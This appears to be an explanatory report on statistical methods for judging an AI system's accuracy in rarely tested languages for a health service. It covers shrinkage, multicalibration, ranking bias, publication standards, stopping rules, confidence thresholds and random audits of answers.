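The offset that makes the average confidence in this language equal 60% is −1.04. Its sampling variance is about 1/(30 × 0.224) = 0.149, where 0.224 is the average of p(1 − p) over the corrected scores. Suppose that the average offset in other languages is −0.40, and that the true offsets vary between languages with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a variance of 0.09. The weight on the language's own offset is then

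0.09/(0.09 + 0.149) = 0.38

and the shrunken offset is 0.38 × (−1.04) + 0.62 × (−0.40) = −0.64. The table shows the corrected scores.

| Original score | Average offset from other languages | This language's own offset | Shrunken offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 86% | 76% | 83% |
| 80% | 73% | 59% | 68% |
| 70% | 61% | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 73% | 60% | 69% |

If these assumptions are right, the average corrected score is typically off by about 7 points with the general offset, 9 with the language's own and 5 with the shrunken one. The shrunken offset gives the general offset as much weight as about 50 marked answers, so a language with 500 marked answers would have about 91% of the weight on its own offset. Neither Du and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested shrunken offsets, so we don't yet know how well they work in practice.

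The average offset is probably too small for rare languages, which is the same danger as with Medicare's small hospitals. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by 3.5 points in Swahili and only 0.8 in German. Instead of shrinking toward the average, the tester can shrink toward an offset that a regression predicts from the amount of text online in each language. An offset also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Xia and colleagues often found that when a model answered the same question in different ways, its wrong answers scored as high as its right ones. In that case the offset will correct the average score, but the nurse still won't know which answer to trust.

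### Multicalibration

An older Hmong speaker asking about a medicine belongs to at least three groups, and the corrections for Hmong, older users and medical questions may conflict. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that correcting each group separately fails once groups overlap or become too many to list. To deal with this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018, which requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list at the same time.

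A typical algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores in which average confidence differs from accuracy. It shifts those scores by the difference and searches again, because the shift may have widened the difference in another group. It stops when no remaining difference exceeds a set tolerance.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups because of how researchers usually define the error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the largest value, over all groups, of

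Σ |average over all cases of (v − y), counting only cases in the group with score v|

The sum is over the possible scores v, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cases outside the group count as zero in the average, so the total is the group's own calibration error multiplied by its share of all cases. If the tester keeps the total below 1%, a group with 10% of the cases can have a calibration error of up to 10 points. For a group with 1% of the cases, the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee.

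The tester can set a stricter limit, but the number of marked cases needed then rises quickly. For ordinary calibration, halving the limit takes about four times as many. The same paper proves that multicalibration can take about eight times as many if the list of groups grows as the limit gets stricter. With a short, fixed list the factor stays at four, but even ten overlapping groups can split the cases into up to 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty.

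*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) relies on a large enough sample in each combination of group and score range that matters. If a language has 30 marked answers, spreading them evenly over five score ranges leaves six in each, and an accuracy measured on six answers has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. An algorithm that corrected every visible difference would mostly be correcting for chance. Multicalibration therefore suits large, overlapping groups, and a single shrunken offset is safer for a language with so few answers.

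Whichever method the tester uses, they should then check the results for each group separately. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) sorts questions by topic and reports the calibration error for the worst topic as well as the average over topics. When groups are very small, the worst result will partly reflect bad luck, so it needs an uncertainty interval like any other estimate.

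## Choosing which groups and cases a person should review

Speakers of a language can find errors that a small test or a confidence score misses, but they only have time to review a few languages and a small share of the answers. The health service therefore has to choose which languages to investigate and which individual answers someone should read before a nurse relies on them.

Suppose the service already uses the system in many languages and wants to investigate any language where accuracy is below 65%. This floor is lower than the 70% it requires before approving a new language.

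### Lists of the worst groups

Ranking the languages by score and starting at the bottom is a misleading way to choose which to review. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) explains why, using maps of US counties. Chance moves a small county's observed rate far up or down, so small counties take too many places at both ends of a list of raw rates. Shrinkage pulls their rates towards the average, so a list of shrunken rates has too many large counties at its ends.

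Gelman and Price simulated kidney cancer rates for about 3,000 counties, giving each county a true rate unrelated to its population. They then listed the tenth of counties with the highest raw rates and the tenth with the highest shrunken rates. The average county had 80,000 people, so the tenth with the highest true rates would average about the same. The counties on the raw list averaged 16,000 people, and those on the shrunken list averaged 190,000. The statistical model was exactly right in this simulation, so a better model would not have fixed the lists.

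This happens because raw scores spread more widely around the predictions than true accuracies do, while shrunken estimates spread less widely. The variance is A for true accuracies, A + D for raw scores and wA for shrunken estimates. The table applies these variances to 1,000 languages with a predicted accuracy of 75% and an A of 0.004, with D based on 60% accuracy as before.

| Questions per language | Languages truly below 65% | Raw scores below 65% | Shrunken estimates below 65% |
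| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 57 | 215 | 1 |
| 60 | 57 | 132 | 13 |
| 400 | 57 | 70 | 45 |

Using probabilities instead of estimates does not solve the problem. Take two languages in which the system scored 60%, one with 20 questions and one with 400. The shrunken estimates are 71% and 62%, with typical errors of 5.5 and 2.3 points. The probability that true accuracy is below the 65% floor is about 13% for the first language and 91% for the second. If the service investigates every language that is more likely than not to be below the floor, it will investigate only the second. The first would qualify only if the system answered 6 or fewer of the 20 questions correctly, which would happen only about 2% of the time even if its true accuracy in that language were 55%.

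Gelman and Price show that ranking by such a probability usually favours either large or small groups, depending on the level chosen. The standardised residual, used earlier to check the model, treats all sizes equally. But the same residual corresponds to different accuracies in different groups. A residual of −2 implies an accuracy of about 69% for a language with 20 questions and 63% for one with 400.

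Maps of shrunken estimates can also mislead by making places with little data look too similar. Few homes in West Virginia had radon measurements, so its counties would look much alike on such a map even if their true levels varied widely. Estimates for rarely tested languages will likewise mostly be close to the average, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the system works about equally well in all of them.

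### Estimates that keep the spread or the ranking

In 1984, Thomas Louis proposed remedying this by stretching the shrunken estimates away from their average until they vary as much as the true values should. When all groups have the same D, this amounts to replacing the weight w with its square root. In the running example, the weight on the language's own score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the estimate for 12 correct answers out of 20 becomes 67.5%.

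If all 1,000 languages have 20 questions, about 57 of the stretched estimates fall below the 65% floor, which matches the number of languages truly below it. But only about 15 of those 57 languages are truly below the floor, because stretching the estimates adds no information about which languages are worst. The method also stretches every group's estimate by the same factor, so it does not remove the bias between small and large groups. If 500 languages have 20 questions and the other 500 have 400, the stretched estimates put about 5 of the first group and 51 of the second below the floor, when the right number is 28 in each.

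Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, wanted one set of estimates that would be reasonably accurate for each group, rank the groups well and show their spread. Their method first estimates the overall distribution of true values. It then calculates each group's average rank over all the values that remain plausible, sorts the groups by that average, and gives each group the value at the matching place in the estimated distribution. Lockwood's *triple_goal* documents a free program that calculates both these estimates and stretched ones.

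In *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) recommend triple-goal estimates for performance evaluations, where one published figure often has to serve all three purposes, though no single figure can be the best for each. These estimates are less useful for deciding what to investigate. The language with 12 correct answers out of 20 could plausibly rank almost anywhere, so its average rank is about a third of the way up the list, while the language with 240 out of 400 ranks about 3% of the way up.

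Gelman and Price suggest drawing several complete sets of plausible true values at random and making a separate map from each. If the model is right and true values are unrelated to sample size, small and large groups appear among the extremes equally often. The language with 20 questions would be below the floor in 13% of the draws, and a language with no data in about 6%. Gelman and Price think several maps would confuse most readers. But a service could use a single random draw to decide which languages get spare reviewing time, which would give every small language some chance of an investigation.

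### A rule with two triggers

The service should investigate a language when its probability of failure is above c/L, where c is the loss from investigating a language and L is the loss from leaving a failing one alone. The threshold is 50% if L is twice c, and 10% if L is ten times c.

This rule depends on how accurate the probability of failure is, and for a small group that probability comes mostly from the model. Suppose languages typically differ from their predictions by 20 points instead of 6, so that A is 0.04. The probability of failure then rises from 91% to 98% for the language with 400 questions, which does not change the service's decision. For the language with 20 questions, it rises from 13% to 56%. The decision about that language would depend on an assumption about other languages, which 20 answers are too few to test.

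So the rule needs a second trigger, based only on a language's own answers, for languages with too little data. Statistical agencies already use such rules to decide which figures to publish. The US National Center for Health Statistics withholds a percentage if it rests on fewer than 30 people or if its 95% interval is at least 30 percentage points wide (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). The minimum of 30 also applies to the effective sample size, so 40 answers with a design effect of 1.5 would not be enough. At 60% accuracy, an interval narrower than 30 points requires nearly 50 answers.

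The table applies both triggers, with a threshold of 50% for probable failure. The intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which the agency chose because its coverage is rarely below 95%.

| Result | Probability of being below 65% | Interval from own answers | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 of 400 | under 1% | 70% to 79% | Neither |
| 240 of 400 | 91% | 55% to 65% | Probable failure |
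| 12 of 20 | 13% | 36% to 81% | Too little knowledge |
| 6 of 20 | 59% | 12% to 54% | Both |

When the system is probably failing in a language, someone who knows that language should read the wrong answers, look for a cause and decide whether to suspend the system. When too little is known about how the system performs in a language, the service needs more marked answers, and until it has them a person should check the system's answers in that language before anyone uses them.

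### What agencies do with unreliable figures

Under its standards, the agency can publish a figure, withhold it, or have a statistician review it before release. A figure needs review if nobody in the sample has the condition, or everybody does. Under the same rule, a statistician would review an AI system's perfect score on 40 questions. For large reports, the agency may skip these reviews and withhold all such figures automatically.

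The standards also call for withholding a percentage if its interval is wider than 130% of the percentage itself, unless the interval is at most 5 points wide. Whether a result can be published can therefore depend on whether it is reported as accuracy or as an error rate. With 54 correct answers out of 60, the interval is about 17 points wide. That is 19% of the 90% accuracy but 167% of the 10% error rate, so under this rule a tester could publish the accuracy but not the error rate. Parker and colleagues would publish the accuracy with a note that the error rate may be unreliable.

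Rare events such as dangerous answers need a different test, because thousands of conversations may contain only a few. For rates, *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, 2022) requires at least 10 events and an interval no wider than 160% of the rate. Six dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations would be too few.

Withholding figures has a drawback for small groups. Parker notes that readers may misinterpret an unreliable figure, especially in a format with no room for error bars, but that an imprecise figure can still be informative. Parker also notes that some small groups may never have enough data to meet the standard, even though people need figures for them to make decisions. The Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) recommend withholding less and marking a figure when its standard error is more than 25% of its value. By that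 criterion alone, 12 out of 20 would need no mark, since its standard error is 18% of its value.

For a health service, whether to publish the figure matters less than what happens afterwards. An agency can withhold a percentage and do nothing more, but people keep using an AI system even when nobody knows how accurate it is.

### Where new tests would change a decision

Most rare languages will set off the second trigger, and the service can't pay for new questions in all of them at once. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in a decision. By that standard, a new test is worth paying for if its result could change what the service does.

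The chance of this is easy to calculate. Let m be the current estimate and V its variance, wD, and let D′ be the sampling variance of the new test. The new test will move the estimate by a random amount with standard deviation

s = V / √(V + D′)

With u as the distance between m and the floor divided by s, the chance of crossing the floor is Φ(−u). To put a value on the test, suppose that without the system the service would use a telephone line that gives the right answer 65% of the time. The expected gain in accuracy from testing is then

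s × (φ(u) − uΦ(−u))

where φ is the height of the normal curve. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) uses a calculation of this kind to decide whether an organisation should run a trial of an AI system. If the information is worth less than the trial costs, it advises against the trial unless there is some other stated reason for it.

The table shows the value of 50 more answers in four languages that already have 50.

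| Result so far | Current estimate | Chance that 50 more answers change the decision | Extra right answers per 10,000 user questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 of 50 | 61% | 6% | 7 |
| 26 of 50 | 65% | 43% | 83 |
| 30 of 50 | 68% | 11% | 14 |
| 40 of 50 | 77% | almost none | almost none |

More testing in the language with the lowest score would help little, because the service already has good reason to stop using the system there. The number of users also matters. If the language with 30 right answers has ten times as many users as the one with 26, testing the first is more useful.

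This calculation can be badly wrong for languages with very little data, because the result depends heavily on A. For the language with 12 out of 20 right, the estimate would fall below the floor only if the system got fewer than 8 of the next 20 right. With A at 0.004, the chance of that is 0.5%, so the test looks like a waste of money. With A at 0.04, the chance that 20 more answers would change the decision is about 40%.

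Rules that look only one step ahead can fail to collect any information, because one more answer can almost never change a decision. In *HB-PVI* (2026), such a rule decided whether to collect labels from each of 47 people to adapt an activity-recognition system to them. At its main settings, it collected no labels from anyone. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) found that even a rule looking further ahead could stop gathering information if it began with no feedback. The service should therefore first bring every language up to the minimum in the second trigger, and use the calculation only to distribute tests after that. Even a few questions are useful, as the gain from ten mathematics templates showed.

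### When to stop testing

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute program that decides during a test whether to continue. It fits a hierarchical Bayesian model to the answers so far and stops when the interval for a group is narrow enough, or when more answers barely narrow it. Pilditch tried it in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. It cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, and the final scores differed from those of the full tests by at most 2.2 points.

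Stopping early can remove far fewer runs from a test that asks 20 questions in a rare language once each. It is also risky when the intervals are too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The program has an extra safeguard for success rates below about 1%, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. A tester looking for rare failures would have to count failures as successes to get the same protection.

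Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop testing when an estimate is precise enough from rules that stop when the evidence settles a decision. Pilditch chose the first kind because most evaluations aim to describe performance, but the health service needs the second. If the system gets 45 of 50 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%, so the service can stop. At the same accuracy, using only answers in that language, it would take nearly 700 questions to narrow a 97% interval to 5 points, the target in Pilditch's tests.

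When a language scores near the floor, a decision rule can take very long to reach a result. Telling 64% from 65% takes nearly 9,000 answers. *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests of language models, notes that comparisons between nearly equal models can use almost the whole budget. If the stopping rule is still not met, the survey recommends testing more, declining to decide or asking a person. The service should set a maximum number of answers in advance, since a mistake about a language one point from the floor does little harm.

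### Confidence thresholds for single answers

A confidence threshold can determine which individual answers go straight to the nurse and which a person reviews first. This normally raises the average accuracy of the unreviewed answers, but it can widen the accuracy gap between some groups and the rest.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed this with five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, using classifiers much older than today's language models. One task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When the classifier answered every case, its accuracy was 65% in the worst group and 77% in the next worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, but the worst group's error rate went from about 1.5 times the other group's to five times. In a task about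 hair colour in photos, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier declined more cases.

The classifiers had learned shortcuts, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Where the shortcut failed, they were often confident but wrong, so a confidence threshold removed many right answers and kept the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found that thresholds improved accuracy in every group when the classifiers were trained to be about equally accurate across groups, but such training requires knowing each training example's group.

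A threshold can also fail small groups by sending too many of their cases to review. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that confidence is usually lowest where data are scarcest, and that minorities are concentrated there. They sorted people in a well-known census dataset into cells with identical recorded characteristics, and 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. But this effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicted pupils' answers to mathematics questions declined 19% to 22% of cases for every gender. It declined more for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder.

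### Escalation in four languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* measured how a single confidence threshold affects the share of answers in each language that go to a larger model. A small language model answered multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and the half of its answers with the lowest confidence went to a larger model from the same family. The study made nine comparisons, covering three model families and three kinds of task.

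The share of questions sent to the larger model differed between languages by 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points. English had the smallest share in five of the nine comparisons and averaged 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla. Giving each language an equal quota removed these gaps. Overall accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in only two comparisons, rising by less than a point in one and falling by less than a point in the other. However, equal quotas did not consistently reduce the differences in accuracy between languages.

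*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* also tested whether low confidence identified the errors that the larger model could correct. It did so fairly well for topic classification, with a ranking score of 71%. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the score was 51%, barely better than chance, although the larger model could have corrected many of the errors. Even in the most confident fifth of answers on this test, between 63% and 86% were wrong.

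The uneven shares should carry over to human review, because they depend only on the first model's confidence scores. The failure on the hard test should also carry over, at least in part, because a person can't use a score unrelated to the errors to find them. But all the models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the percentages may be quite different for current systems.

The disadvantage of equal quotas was small with a larger model, but it may not be with human reviewers. A larger model can take any number of questions in any of the four languages, and it often fails on the same questions as the smaller one. On the hard test, both models were wrong about two thirds of the time. A doctor who speaks the language might correct most of those errors, while a reviewer who doesn't might correct very few. An equal quota may also be unfair, because a language with more errors needs more review.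 If the system is overconfident in that language, a shared threshold will send too few of the wrong answers in that language to a person.

Setting a separate threshold for each group deals with this more directly. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use this approach to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit such as 10%. With a single threshold, error rates exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed. With separate thresholds, two of the three language models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder benchmark, the method either declined every question or, for one model, still let some groups exceed the limit.

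A rare language usually has too few marked answers to set its own threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, a tester needs at least 29 accepted answers with no mistakes, or 44 if five groups must all meet the limit at once. When a group has fewer than 30 marked answers, Salem and colleagues use the threshold of the larger group it belongs to. The guarantee then covers the larger group but not the language itself, so relying on it for that language means borrowing strength again.

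### Reviewers' time and languages

*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system defers does not determine whether its use is acceptable, because that also depends on what happens to those cases. Suppose the threshold sends 200 answers a day to review and the staff can read 120. If the service releases the other 80 unread, the threshold has made no difference to them. It is safer to withhold those answers by default and refer the users to a nurse, much as the statistics agency withholds flagged figures it has no time to review.

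The benefit of reviewing an answer depends on the chance that it is wrong, the chance that the reviewer will notice, and the harm the error would do. When time is short, the answers with the lowest confidence scores are therefore not always the best ones to review. Suppose 20% of the flagged Spanish answers and 40% of the flagged Hmong answers are wrong. The reviewers speak Spanish and catch 80% of the errors, but they read Hmong through machine translation and catch only 40%. Reviewing 100 flagged answers in either language then catches 16 errors, but misses 4 in Spanish and 24 in Hmong.

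Equal quotas would therefore give Hmong speakers much less protection. A reviewer who reads a translation may notice a dose that is ten times too high but miss a word that Hmong speakers would misunderstand. The translation can also hide an error by turning a garbled sentence into a sensible one. If the service has one Hmong-speaking nurse for a few hours a week, the nurse should review Hmong answers first, even if Spanish answers have lower scores. When the nurse is unavailable, withholding flagged Hmong answers is safer than counting a reading of the translation as a full review.

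### Random audits of unflagged answers

The service also needs people to check a random sample of the unflagged answers, just as it would for an automated judge.

Suppose the system gives 500 answers a month in one language and the threshold flags 150. Reviewers read all 150 and find 60 wrong, or 40%. They also read 35 of the 350 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and find 7 wrong, or 20%. At that rate, about 70 of the 350 are wrong. So more wrong answers reach nurses than go to review, even though the flagged answers are wrong twice as often.

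The two counts give an estimate of the system's accuracy before review, (500 − 60 − 70)/500 = 74%, with a standard error of a little under 5 points. The tester can add this direct estimate, which is based on real use, to the small-area model. After a few months of such audits, the language will have enough answers of its own that the second trigger no longer applies.

The audit should take a fixed number of answers from each language rather than a fixed share, because a 2% sample would include only 7 of the 350 answers. Even 35 answers without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%, so the service should combine several months of results before relaxing its threshold. It should also keep auditing when the audits find no mistakes, because the system, its users or their questions may change.

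It helps to mix the audited answers into the ordinary queue without marking them. A reviewer who knows that the system was confident may read less carefully and miss the confident errors the audit is meant to find.
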